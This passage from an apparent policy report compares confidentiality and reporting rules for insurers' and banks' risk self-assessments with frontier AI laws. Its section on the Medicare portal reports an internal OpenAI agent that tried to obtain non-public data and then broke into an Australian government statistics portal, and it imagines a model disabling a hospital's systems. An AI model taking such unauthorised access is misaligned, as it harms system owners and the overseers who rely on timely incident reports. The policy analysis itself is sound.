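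This is a stronger deterrent to leaks than anything in the Model Act. But it binds only the people who receive a firm's information, so a claimant can still seek the firm's own copy in court. It also makes supervisors harder to hold to account, because a regulator that wants to publish a firm's figures after a collapse, as the FSA did with RBS, needs consent or a legal exception.

### When the hazard in the report comes true

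Suppose an American version of the river-valley insurer writes in its ORSA Summary Report that a major flood could leave it unable to pay claims. The board puts off buying more reinsurance. The flood comes, the insurer pays late, and families who can't rebuild their homes sue it under state law for selling cover it knew it might not be able to honour.

They can't get the department's copy or question the examiner who read it. But Section 8 covers documents "in the possession of or control of" the department, and California's law, as published by FindLaw, and the Code of Virginia have the same limit. On an ordinary reading, the section doesn't protect the identical copy in the insurer's files.

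The families have the better argument, though a judge who cared more about the Act's purpose than its wording could disagree. The insurer could reasonably reply that under Section 1 of the Model Act the report shall "in no event" be subject to public disclosure, and that shielding the department's copy achieves little if the families can get an identical one from the insurer. But giving a document to the other side's lawyers isn't public disclosure, and a judge can order them to keep it secret. Courts also tend to read privileges narrowly.

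Under the OCC's proposal, a business plan on a bank's own computer would not be confidential supervisory information, but the copy the bank sent to the OCC would be. A document the bank prepared for the agency's supervision would stay restricted even in the bank's hands. By that test, the ORSA Summary Report would be protected even in the insurer's hands, because insurers write it to file with regulators. If staff wrote a paper on flood risk for the board, only a copy sent to the regulator would be protected.

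Drafts, board papers and emails have even less protection, because most of them never reach the department. The commissioner can ask for supporting papers, and section 8 protects the department's copies but not the originals. Attorney-client privilege would protect requests for legal advice, but not an ordinary draft copied to a lawyer.

Companies have also asked courts to recognise a "self-critical analysis" privilege for frank internal reviews. American judges have treated it unevenly:

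- In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal trial court in Washington protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings that had reviewed a patient's care. It thought that doctors would stop speaking frankly if their comments could be used in malpractice suits.
- In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews from an injured seaman. It reasoned that companies have plenty of other reasons to review safety and rarely stop because a review might come out in court.

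An ORSA is more like the shipping company's reviews. It is routine and forward-looking, and the insurer must do it whether or not it is privileged. The risk of discovery might make the report vaguer, but the insurer can't legally skip the assessment.

State legislators have also drafted a privilege for insurers' reviews of whether they comply with the law. The *Insurance Compliance Self-Evaluative Privilege Model Act* (2022), which the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) first adopted in 1998, covers the drafts and notes that section 8 leaves out. It also limits the commissioner, who can use a compelled audit only to check whether the insurer has fixed the problem or has a suitable plan to fix it. But it applies to voluntary audits and excludes documents that the law expressly requires a firm to develop or maintain, so an ORSA seems to fall outside it.

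None of these rules makes the underlying facts secret. The families can ask for the number of policies in the valley, the reinsurance contracts and the list of mortgages, and their lawyers can question the chief risk officer under oath about what the insurer knew. Without the report, though, the families would have to redo the flood analysis at their own expense.

| Material | Public-records request | The families' lawsuit | The commissioner's own action |
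|---|---|---|---|
| Department's copy of the report | Exempt | Protected | Usable |
| NAIC's or a consultant's copy | Exempt | Protected | Commissioner can use the department's copy |
| Insurer's own copy | Not a government record | Probably obtainable | Obtainable |
| Drafts and board papers kept by the insurer | Not government records | Obtainable unless another privilege applies | Supporting papers obtainable on request |
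| Underlying facts | Depends on where else they appear | Obtainable | Obtainable |

Section 8 keeps the report from competitors and journalists but gives the insurer much less protection from people it has harmed. If firms are guarded because they fear lawsuits, an insurer's lawyers may still advise it to write the report cautiously.

### Does secrecy make firms candid?

The usual case for confidentiality assumes that publicity makes firms less candid, that candour improves supervision, and that supervisors act on what they learn. If supervisors do nothing with a candid report, confidentiality benefits only the firm.

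The claim that publicity makes firms guarded is plausible but hard to test. In its 1992 opinion, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that bank managers have to be open with examiners, that examiners have to be frank in return, and that neither would do this as well without a privilege. The OCC uses the same reasoning and adds that disclosing a bank's weaknesses could drive away customers or even cause a run. Neither the court nor the OCC measured how much banks hold back.

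There is better evidence on how publicity affects supervisors. Since 1989, Congress has required American bank regulators to publish their formal enforcement orders. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares orders from before and after the change. Afterwards, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on publicly visible signals. The orders became more complex and contained more boilerplate. There was also some sign that banks under an order lost uninsured deposits, whose owners stand to lose most if a bank fails.

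The growth in boilerplate suggests that people write more defensively for the public, although these writers were regulators, not banks. The loss of deposits supports the OCC's worry about runs. But the 1989 law came during a crisis among savings institutions and strengthened regulators' powers in other ways, which weakens the comparison. The law also covers formal orders, which contain far less detail about a bank's thinking than an ICAAP or ORSA, and publishing a document is different from giving it to one litigant under a court order.

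It is easier to show that candour helps the supervisor. The FSA found the gap in RBS's first ICAAP because the bank had disclosed its confidence level. If RBS had reported only the total, the FSA would have had to work out the reason on its own. But confidentiality doesn't guarantee that a firm understands its own risks. HBOS also reported in confidence and still badly underestimated the concentration in its lending.

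The claim that supervisors act on what they learn is the weakest of the three. The FSA left most of RBS's gap unaddressed, and Tennessee's insurance department was slow to act on the Frankel fraud. In both cases, secrecy kept outsiders from learning about the inaction until after the damage. The research on enforcement orders, though limited, suggests regulators act sooner when the public can see what they do.

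The candour argument therefore supports protecting a firm's account of its weaknesses, but it is a much weaker reason to hide what the supervisor did about them. The OCC's proposal partly separates the two. The agency would generally release records at least 25 years old on request, unless a public-records exemption applied and there was good cause to withhold them. By then most of the staff involved would have left, and the criticisms would no longer apply to the bank. Release would help historians, but it would come too late to help anyone hold a current supervisor to account.

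Regulators have also begun to doubt that more secrecy always makes banks safer. Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* describes a June 2026 proposal by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, to let banks share supervisory information for legitimate business purposes under a confidentiality agreement. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in January that overly broad secrecy can hinder useful cooperation on risk. Neither proposal would give injured customers automatic access to a bank's files.

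### What the AI laws keep secret

California's SB 53 exempts summaries of internal risk, reports of critical safety incidents and employees' reports of dangers from the state's public-records law. The state can pass incident reports and summaries to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The law has no equivalent of section 8's rules on subpoenas, discovery, officials' testimony or waiver. New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same template and doesn't appear to add them.

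SB 53 also lets a developer redact the documents it must publish, for much the same reasons. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This helps someone who later sues, because they know that something is missing and that the developer still has it.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, when they apply the law. They must request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. Like Britain's section 348, Article 78 binds the authorities but gives the developer no privilege in court. The deletion rule has the same drawback as the ban on a permanent NAIC database. If the AI Office deletes the data behind a model report too soon, it can't check the developer's predictions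 against what the model later did.

### Why AI needs a different balance

Suppose Heron, the large developer from the previous section, tells a state agency in a confidential summary that one of its internal models can break into other organisations' networks. Three months later the model shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital has never bought anything from Heron, so it couldn't negotiate a warranty, ask for a lower price or switch to a safer supplier. Policyholders at least chose their insurer, and state guaranty funds usually pay part of their claims if the insurer fails. A lawsuit may be the hospital's only remedy, and the summary may be its best evidence that Heron knew of the danger.

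The risk of a run is also much lower for AI developers than for banks. A bank can fail because its depositors read about a problem and withdraw their money on the same day. Heron might lose customers and investors if the public learned about its model, but losing business because a product is dangerous is mostly how a market should work. Protecting trade secrets and encouraging candour are still good reasons for some secrecy.

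Developers would object that they will write bland summaries if plaintiffs can read them, and some probably would. But a developer that leaves out a known hazard takes a risk, because its engineers' emails are discoverable and a jury may think worse of a company that knew about a hazard and didn't report it. A law could also require developers to name specific hazards, so that a vague summary would itself be a breach. State AI laws do not currently require enough specificity, so extending privilege to the developer's own copy now would take a remedy away from plaintiffs without securing better information in return.

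Dangerous technical detail needs strong protection because it could help an attacker. An assessment might explain how testers got a model to help design a pathogen, or describe a weakness that would let someone steal the model's weights. Court cases and public debate do not normally require this information to be made public.

Bank regulators have recently faced a similar problem with security data. This data includes network diagrams, results of penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and specific weaknesses in a bank's computer controls, according to American Banker's *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* that in July 2026 the agencies said they would limit the sending and storing of highly sensitive information and use alternatives such as reviewing it on site. The Federal Reserve (2026) and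 the other agencies also promised to tell banks about a material breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them, but banks can't sue to enforce this promise.

An AI supervisor could read the most dangerous material at the developer's offices and take away only its own conclusions. This would reduce the damage from a leak, but it could leave the supervisor with too little on file to explain its decision later. The supervisor should therefore keep a record of what it read, what it asked for and what the developer agreed to do, and the developer should have to preserve the originals.

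The rest of the assessment needs less protection. A sensible law would exempt it from public-records requests and provide that filing it doesn't waive any privilege, as section 8 does. It would also state that the developer's own copy, its drafts and the facts remain open to discovery, and that a judge decides who may see sensitive passages. The five factors from the Fleet/Norstar case would be a good starting point, because they let the judge weigh the seriousness of the harm against the effect on future reports.

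Wisconsin applies a stricter test to insurers' other filings, but not to ORSAs. It presumes the filings are confidential, and anyone who wants one has to show a court by clear and convincing evidence that the public interest substantially outweighs the potential harm to the insurer. That test might suit a journalist's request for Heron's summary, but it would be too hard on the hospital, which has already been harmed and can't know exactly what the summary contains before seeing it.

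Secrecy should also end much sooner than the 25 years in the OCC's proposal. The commercial value of a developer's assessment probably fades within a few years, as newer models replace the one it describes. A law could require the release of the assessment and the supervisor's response a fixed time after the developer stops using the model, except for weapons instructions and unfixed security flaws, which would be withheld for as long as they remain dangerous.

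## Annual cycles, event triggers and the pace of AI releases

A candid self-assessment can still be out of date by the time the supervisor reads it. How outdated it is depends on how often the firm assesses its risks, how often it reports the results, and which events require it to do either early. Laws often set these three requirements separately, so a firm can know about a new danger for months before it has to tell anyone.

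### Reassess now, report next year

The American ORSA requires a new assessment whenever an insurer's risks change significantly (section 4 of the Model Act), but limits the Summary Report to one a year (section 5). The commissioner therefore can't demand a second report in the same year, even after a takeover. The Act also doesn't require the insurer to disclose that it has reassessed. The commissioner would probably hear about a takeover through other laws, but might not hear that the insurer had loosened its standards for accepting customers.

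The figures also age when nothing dramatic happens. Suppose a report describes an insurer's position on 31 December 2025. If the insurer files it on 1 July 2026, the figures are six months old at filing and 18 months old when the next annual report replaces them. If it files on 1 December, they are 11 months old at filing and 23 months old when replaced.

### Who decides that something has changed?

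The Act doesn't define a "significant" change, so the insurer decides what counts. The event trigger can therefore cover events that nobody thought to list. But an insurer that wants to avoid reassessing can call a change minor, and the commissioner can't challenge that judgement without knowing about the change.

British bank supervision before the 2008 crisis relied more on the individual capital ratio that the FSA set for each bank. A fall below it was a warning sign whatever the bank thought of its own risks. A ratio is easier to check than a judgement about whether a change is significant, but it can react late. RBS did not tell the FSA until April 2008, about six months after buying ABN AMRO, that it had probably fallen below its ratio. A rule that named large acquisitions as a trigger would have required a new assessment in the autumn of 2007.

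AI developers have no agreed measure comparable to a capital ratio. A law for them would therefore need to name the events that always trigger a new assessment and include a general clause like section 4 to cover other events.

### 1 July or 1 December?

In 2026 American regulators and insurers argued over whether every ORSA Summary Report should arrive by the same date. Each insurer currently tells the commissioner when to expect its report. According to a drafting note in the NAIC's Model Act, this is because insurers do their strategic planning at different times of year and the commissioner should get the most current information.

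Supervisors carry out their yearly review of each insurance group, the holding company analysis, in October. One respondent to the NAIC's 2025 survey proposed a filing date of 1 July so that supervisors could use the ORSA in that review. Another supported a single national date but wanted 1 December. This respondent wrote that it takes time to model the scenarios, carry out the controls, take the results to the board and sign the attestation, and that a report due on 1 July would come before the board had finished its oversight. The NAIC's staff recommended considering a national date before October.

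The 2026 manual does not set a national filing date. At a closed meeting on 21 May, regulators decided to ask the states which of them already had filing dates, and left the question of a national date to the drafting groups. Under the new wording, an insurer's planning cycle can determine the timing unless its home state has adopted a date. The manual also says that oversight is generally better when the report arrives early enough for regulators to read it alongside the October review.

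Insurers objected even to this in letters published by the NAIC. NAMIC argued that the new clause could encourage states to set dates, and that insurers might then have to change when they assess their risks. UnitedHealth Group, a large health insurer, said the existing timing fitted insurers' annual planning and gave the most complete view of their risks. The regulators kept the wording. When the chair of the NAIC's Financial Condition Committee asked on 14 August whether anything in its groups' reports needed more discussion, nobody raised the point. Forvis Mazars' *July 2026 NAIC-Related Activity* (2026) nevertheless lists the filing time frame as one of the matters regulators and industry still dispute. Under the NAIC's ordinary procedure, a national date agreed by the drafting groups could not apply before 1 January 2028.

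The regulators want a report that is useful for their October review, and the insurers want one that reflects what their boards decided. A report filed on 1 December 2026 would not be reviewed until October 2027, when its December 2025 figures would be 22 months old. But if the deadline fell before the board had finished, staff would write the report mainly to meet it, and the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) would be less the insurer's own.

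The claim that six months is too short is harder to accept, because Australian insurers file within three months of the end of their reporting period, with a board-approved declaration from the CEO. That deadline runs from each insurer's own reporting period, which suggests a compromise. American states could let each insurer choose when to do its planning, require the report within, say, 60 days of the board receiving it, and ask for a one-page update each September. Insurers would keep their calendars but could no longer hold a finished report for months.

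### How quickly the models change

Even the earlier of the two dates would be far too late for frontier AI. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) counts 17 changes of the leading model from February 2024 through June 2026. The median leader held its place for about seven weeks, and at that rate the lead would change about seven times between two annual reports. Some of those changes happened because one company overtook another, so the count doesn't measure how often a single developer's risks change.

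Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026 give a better idea of that:

- 9 June: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share a system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's capabilities and risks.
- 24 July: Claude Opus 5, going by the date on which the ARC Prize Foundation published its test results.
- 1 September: Claude Fable 5.1, according to 9to5Mac.
- 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, according to Reuters.
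- Late September: Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp.

That makes six models in about 16 weeks. An annual report filed on 1 July would have covered only the first two, as the other four appeared within the next three months. A report filed on 1 December could have covered all six, but only after their release.

Release counts are a crude measure, because a ".1" version may add little risk and a company may use a much more capable model internally for months before it releases anything. But they show that an annual report would mostly describe models the developer had already replaced.

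### Five possible triggers

A law could instead require a new assessment, a report or both when a specified event occurs. The table applies five possible triggers to Heron, the invented developer.

| Trigger | A case it would miss | A needless case it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Heron lets an existing model work for days with internet access | A smaller, cheaper version of a model Heron has already assessed |
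| Capability threshold | A dangerous ability that Heron doesn't test for | A model just over the threshold, when Heron already applies the stricter safeguards to all its models |
| Internal use | An agent in a test, if Heron doesn't count tests as use | Staff try a new version for summarising meetings, with no access to other systems |
| Rise in training compute | A large gain from better tools or longer running time | A huge training run that produces a model no better than the last |
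| Incident | A danger that hasn't yet caused harm, or that nobody has noticed | An agent breaks into a dummy network that Heron built for it to attack |

The compute trigger is the easiest to verify, and companies have already used it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for more efficient methods. Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite used a fourfold increase. If Heron's effective compute grew tenfold, it would pass three doublings (2, 4 and 8 times the original) but only one fourfold step. Anthropic's policy also sensibly required a new assessment after six months' worth of accumulated improvements from methods other than increasing compute.

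The new-model trigger has the most serious gap, because what a model can do depends partly on its permissions. An assessment of a chatbot is of little use for judging the same model once it can run code, use passwords and work unsupervised. A law could fix this by treating a model as new when its access or independence increases substantially.

### What the AI rules already require

The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act each combine a regular schedule with some of these triggers.

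| | Regular schedule | New or changed model | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Updated report at least every six months on a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Report before the model goes on the market; update if the case for its safety is materially undermined | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | Summary of internal risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Report on release of a new or substantially modified model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
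| New York, from 2027 | The same, but the oversight office must agree to another schedule | The same | 72 hours |

The six-month update may matter less than it appears. A company can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the existing model hasn't changed. At Anthropic's release pace in 2026, a model might no longer be among the company's most capable after six months.

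The Code's update trigger is more valuable. A company has to revise its report and send the revision to the AI Office if, for example, the model gains new tools or a similar model is involved in a serious incident. This avoids the mismatch in the Model Act, because the event that requires a reassessment also requires a report. California and New York have nothing similar for models that stay inside the company. If Heron gave an internal model much wider access the day after it filed a quarterly summary, the state might not hear about it for three months.

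Company policies can call for reports more often than once a year, but they are easier to change. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. On that schedule, the next report after one published at the start of June might not appear until December, when all six of the summer's models would already be out. System cards fill some of the gap, but each describes particular models rather than the company's overall risk.

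### The Medicare portal

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 provides a practical test. An internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was assigned to research medical spending in Australia. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

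OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called both the delay and the method of notification unacceptable.

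The next table compares that email with other reporting rules, assuming that each rule covered the incident and that OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August.

| Rule | Notice due | Days after 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 72 hours | 15 August | 3 |
| EU Code's limit for serious cybersecurity breaches | 17 August | 5 |
| California's 15 days | 27 August | 15 |
| *What OpenAI did* | *10 September* | *29* |
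| Quarterly summary at the end of September | 30 September | 49 |
| Annual report due on 1 December | 1 December | 111 |
| Annual report due on 1 July | 1 July 2027 | 323 |

OpenAI took longer than any of the three incident deadlines allows, but much less time than an annual report would have taken. Under a rule like the Model Act's, it would have had to reassess its risks in August but could have waited until its next filing date to tell the supervisor.

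The rules may not have covered the incident. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer, so the portal breach probably falls outside it. New York's law wasn't yet in force. The EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches is a closer fit, but it's unclear whether it would apply to an internal model that broke into an Australian website. Even if these rules had applied, OpenAI would have had to notify agencies in Europe or the United States, and Australia would have learned of the incident only if OpenAI or one of those agencies told it.

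The other four triggers would probably have missed the incident as well. OpenAI wasn't releasing the model to the public, and the agent was doing research rather than being tested on its hacking ability, so neither a release nor a capability result would have prompted a report. A developer could also argue that running an agent in an internal evaluation is not "internal use". An incident trigger fits best, but one worded to cover only successful break-ins would have missed the failed attempt on the health institute that came just before.

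The agent got in 83 days before OpenAI sent its email, and 54 of those days passed before the company is known to have noticed. An incident deadline would not have shortened those 54 days, because such deadlines usually start when the company becomes aware of the incident. This gives more time to companies that check less often. A law could require developers to check the records of agents with internet access within a fixed period. With a one-week limit on checking and the EU Code's five days for reporting, the notice would have been due by 1 July.

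The government was also slow. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia reported the incident to the national cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. A reporting duty should therefore name a staffed contact and set a deadline for the agency to pass reports on.

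### Would more reports just mean more paperwork?

The case against frequent reporting is that companies will fill in the forms without thinking and supervisors will stop reading them. American insurers have some evidence for this, since their ORSA reports grow every year. A supervisor can also fall behind on a single document, as the FSA did with RBS's first ICAAP.

Reporting once a year doesn't prevent paperwork. Insurers' reports grew even on an annual schedule, because each one had to repeat and add to the last. A better approach is to ask for a full assessment once a year and a short notice when a trigger is met. The notice would describe what had changed, whether it altered the company's conclusions about risk, and what the company had done in response.

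Marking up the previous report would not be enough. When the NAIC's manual mentioned in 2026 that some insurers send a tracked-changes version, the ACLI warned that readers might spend their time on immaterial edits and overlook significant risks. NAMIC made a similar point about changes of wording. A developer could also make a dangerous change to a model's permissions and leave its report unchanged.

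The number of notices would be manageable. If five developers each sent six release notices and four quarterly updates a year, they would produce 50 documents, a sixth of the roughly 300 ORSA reports the NAIC expected each year. Incident reports would be harder to limit, because a company that runs billions of agent tasks could report thousands of trivial faults to protect itself. The duty to report incidents should therefore cover cases in which a model gets into, or seriously tries to get into, a system it has no permission to use. Minor faults should be reported as a quarterly total.

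A supervisor should also be able to end a reporting requirement that no longer helps. If the supervisor has not asked about or acted on anything in four consecutive quarterly updates, the developer could apply to report less often, and the supervisor would have to agree or explain why not.

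## Supervisory challenge: what happens after the report is filed

A supervisor can respond to a self-assessment in several ways, from reading it to fining the firm. The table lists them in order of force, using the river-valley insurer as the example.

| Response | For the river-valley insurer | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | An analyst notices the £150m flood estimate | Every supervisor that receives a report |
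| Question | The analyst asks where the mortgaged houses are | Every insurance and bank supervisor |
| Demand more | The insurer hands over its flood model and board papers | American insurance commissioners; the EU's AI Office, for AI models |
| Order the work redone | The insurer recalculates with the flood and mortgage losses arriving together | Insurance supervisors that follow ICP 16 |
| Require capital | The insurer must hold £25m more | APRA and the PRA, for insurers and banks |
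| Restrict business | The insurer must stop paying dividends or selling policies in the valley | Bank supervisors under the Basel framework; the European Commission, for AI models |
| Penalise | The insurer pays a fine | American commissioners, for late reports; the Commission, for AI developers |

The American ORSA Model Act lets a commissioner read an insurer's report, ask questions about it, demand more information, and fine the insurer for filing late. Any power between demanding information and imposing that fine has to come from other insurance laws. California's AI law leaves a wider gap, with no powers between receiving a summary that nobody has to review and suing the developer.

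### How American states review an ORSA

Analysts in a state insurance department review the ORSA Summary Report with a template and use the results in their wider financial analysis of the insurer.

Much of the questioning is informal. According to minutes the NAIC published for its July 2026 meeting, Iowa's Mike Yanacheak explained that he discusses specific ORSA questions directly with the insurer. The ACLI had asked for more worked examples in the manual, and NAIC staff replied that regulators were wary of being too prescriptive. Private conversations suit an assessment that belongs to the insurer, but two insurers with the same weakness can get different questions in different states without knowing it.

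Missouri's insurance department offered more systematic help in a note attached to its comments on the manual. An insurer without a full statistical model could list perhaps ten events that might happen in the next year, treat the most likely one as normal, and work out how much capital each of the others would destroy. An insurer that relies on the regulators' RBC formula could recalculate the formula's inputs for each event. If the river-valley insurer had done this before it bought more reinsurance, it would have found that the flood would wipe out its capital.

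State regulators also evaluate how other states' departments reviewed their ORSA reports, including whether the departments used the template and carried the findings into their financial analysis. The NAIC scheduled a peer review session for 25 to 27 August 2026 in Kansas City, for six states and one observer. Peer review is a better test of supervision than the IAIS questionnaire, which relied on supervisors' written answers. But the NAIC shares the resulting "sound practices" only with regulators, so insurers and the public can't find out what reviewers tend to miss.

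### What the ECB found in banks' models

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest euro-area banks and reviews each one every year. In the 2025 round, capital requirements and guidance for 2026 averaged 15.6% of risk-weighted assets (ECB, 2025). About 2.1 percentage points of that was the Pillar 2 requirement, which the ECB sets separately for each bank. For six banks, it included an add-on averaging 0.16 points for lending to highly indebted companies.

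ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, announced that its Pillar 2 requirement would rise from 2.25% to 2.60%, mainly because of its interest-only mortgages. For a bank with €100bn of risk-weighted assets, the same increase would require €350m more capital. The ECB has also removed some add-ons for banks that fixed weaknesses in how they managed leverage, according to Retail Banker International's *ECB reduces capital requirements* (2025). Banks therefore have a financial reason to fix the problems that led to an add-on.

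Most of the ECB's demands concern how a bank is run. According to the consultancy iason (2025), 100 banks received such qualitative measures in 2025, and the ECB has warned that it will move up an "escalation ladder" to enforcement if banks leave old deficiencies unfixed.

The ECB's most intensive challenge was to the models that banks use to calculate their Pillar 1 capital. These are different from an ICAAP, but they also produce a firm's own estimates of its risks. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, in a project that began in 2016. The investigators made more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them serious. The ECB then issued 253 decisions, 74% of which restricted or modified how a bank could use its model. It estimated that the restrictions and approved model changes would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the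 models by 12%, or about €275bn.

The ECB attributes some of the findings to different national readings of the rules and to a lack of earlier guidance, so the banks had not necessarily skewed their figures on purpose. Still, supervisors had approved the models, and nobody had corrected these errors before.

The ECB often imposed a restriction immediately and lifted it only after the bank had fixed the model. Banks could have 18 months or longer to make the fix, so without the restriction they would have held too little capital in the meantime.

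The review also found that the ECB tended to order banks to change what they were doing when the rules prescribed a method, but more often asked them to document, analyse and justify their approach when they could design their own. In any self-assessment regime, a supervisor finds it hard to call a firm's own method wrong without a standard to judge it by, and may settle for a better explanation of the method.

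### British buffers and American stress tests

In Britain, the PRA uses a bank's ICAAP to set two additional amounts of capital. Pillar 2A covers risks that the common formula misses, and the PRA buffer covers losses the bank might suffer in a severe downturn. If the PRA finds significant weaknesses in a bank's risk management or governance, it can increase the buffer by 10% to 40% of the bank's core capital requirement. For a bank required to hold £10bn of core capital, the increase would be £1bn to £4bn, even if its loans are sound.

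The Federal Reserve has relied more on its own stress tests. From 2011 it reviewed large American banks' capital plans every year, and it could object to a plan on qualitative grounds even if the bank had enough capital to pass the test. It objected to Citigroup's plan on such grounds in 2014, citing weaknesses in how the bank projected losses in its global operations, and Citigroup couldn't go ahead with its planned increases in dividends and share buybacks. Such an objection was a public judgment that a bank's self-assessment was inadequate, and it immediately cost shareholders money.

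In 2019 the Federal Reserve stopped objecting to most banks' capital plans on qualitative grounds. Since 2020 it has used each bank's stress-test losses to set a capital buffer of at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. It can still criticise a bank's planning in private, but it now relies mainly on the stress-test results.

In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging two years of stress test results to make banks' capital buffers less volatile, and publishing its models and scenarios for comment. In early 2026 it decided to leave existing buffers in place until 2027 while it revised the models. Publishing a model helps banks find its mistakes, but it also helps them choose investments whose risk the model underestimates. An AI supervisor would face the same choice about whether to publish its tests, because a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to answer them.

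### Do firms shade the figures?

If firms reported their risks honestly, supervisors could skip much of this work. Economists have tested firms' honesty mainly on banks, because banks' own risk estimates affect how much capital they must hold and can be checked against later losses.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied Germany's move to Basel II. From 2007 a German bank could apply to use its own estimate of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital the bank had to hold. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample did so, but they held about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years two banks could lend to the same company when only one of them had approval so far to use its estimate to calculate capital.

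Estimates of a company's chance of default that affected a bank's capital requirement were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that did not, for the same company in the same year. If a bank awaiting approval put the chance of default at 0.38%, the median in the study, a bank whose estimate affected its capital requirement would typically put it at 0.27% to 0.30%. That would lower its capital requirement for the loan by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%.

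Losses on the loans with the lower estimates were at least as high. Interest rates on them were too, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it. The gap was widest when a bank had most to gain, such as when it was short of capital. Using actual defaults instead of the banks' estimates would have raised required capital for these loans by €34.7bn, or 76%.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing borrowers didn't change significantly when their loans moved to the new system, and the problem was worse in loans made after the reform. The incentive seems to have made the models work less well on new loans. Supervisors would find this harder to catch than a manager altering a figure, and they had already examined and approved every model.

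American data point the same way. Several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 banks on 14,870 shared loans and credit lines between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default, by as much as one percentage point. The pattern held when they compared each bank with itself over time, so it isn't just that some banks are more optimistic than others. It was stronger for privately held borrowers, about whom outsiders know less.

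Banks also estimate what they could lose on their trading in a day. At the usual 99% confidence level, losses should exceed the estimate on about one day in 100, or 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly results from large American, European and Canadian banks for 2002 to 2013:

| Period | Average breaches per quarter |
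|---|---|
| Expected at 99% confidence | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. A supervisor who looked only at the average for the whole period would have missed this, because on average the models looked slightly cautious.

A poor model could produce the same result if it failed just as the bank was losing money. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a rule that raises a bank's capital requirement, and brings closer scrutiny, once it has had five breaches in a year. A bank has a strong reason to avoid a fifth breach but less reason to avoid a sixth, because the fifth has already triggered much of the penalty. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks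 just under it. Banks with five breaches probably have somewhat worse models than banks with four, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Sizova also found evidence of under-reporting in a larger data set.

Honest mistakes should make estimates too high about as often as too low, and shouldn't depend on how much capital a bank has. The studies therefore make a strong case that firms understate risk when a lower estimate saves them money. The case is weaker for the American and Swiss ORSAs, which don't set the insurer's capital requirement. An insurer may still want to look safe, but it gains less from it.

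### The case for a lighter touch

Behn and colleagues think the evidence supports simpler, more transparent rules that give banks less discretion, because supervisors can't reliably detect this behaviour in complex models. They are probably right about minimum capital, and Basel III did limit how far a bank's models could reduce its requirement. But a simple rule can't cover a risk that its drafters didn't think of, such as the flood in the valley, so it works best as a floor beneath the firm's own assessment.

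Intensive supervisory challenge also takes a lot of resources. The ECB's review of banks' internal models took about five years and was the largest project its supervisors had run. Firms have to commit staff time too, and fix the problems that supervisors find.

A more serious worry is that challenge makes firms' estimates more alike. Suppose five banks put a borrower's chance of default at 0.4%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2%. The supervisor questions the bank that reported 0.4%, and the next year it reports 0.9%. It may have corrected an error that lowered its capital requirement, or it may have known something good about the borrower and decided not to argue. Plosser and Santos warn that banks compared in this way may report what they expect other banks to report. If all five then underestimate the risk for the same reason, they will be short of capital at the same time.

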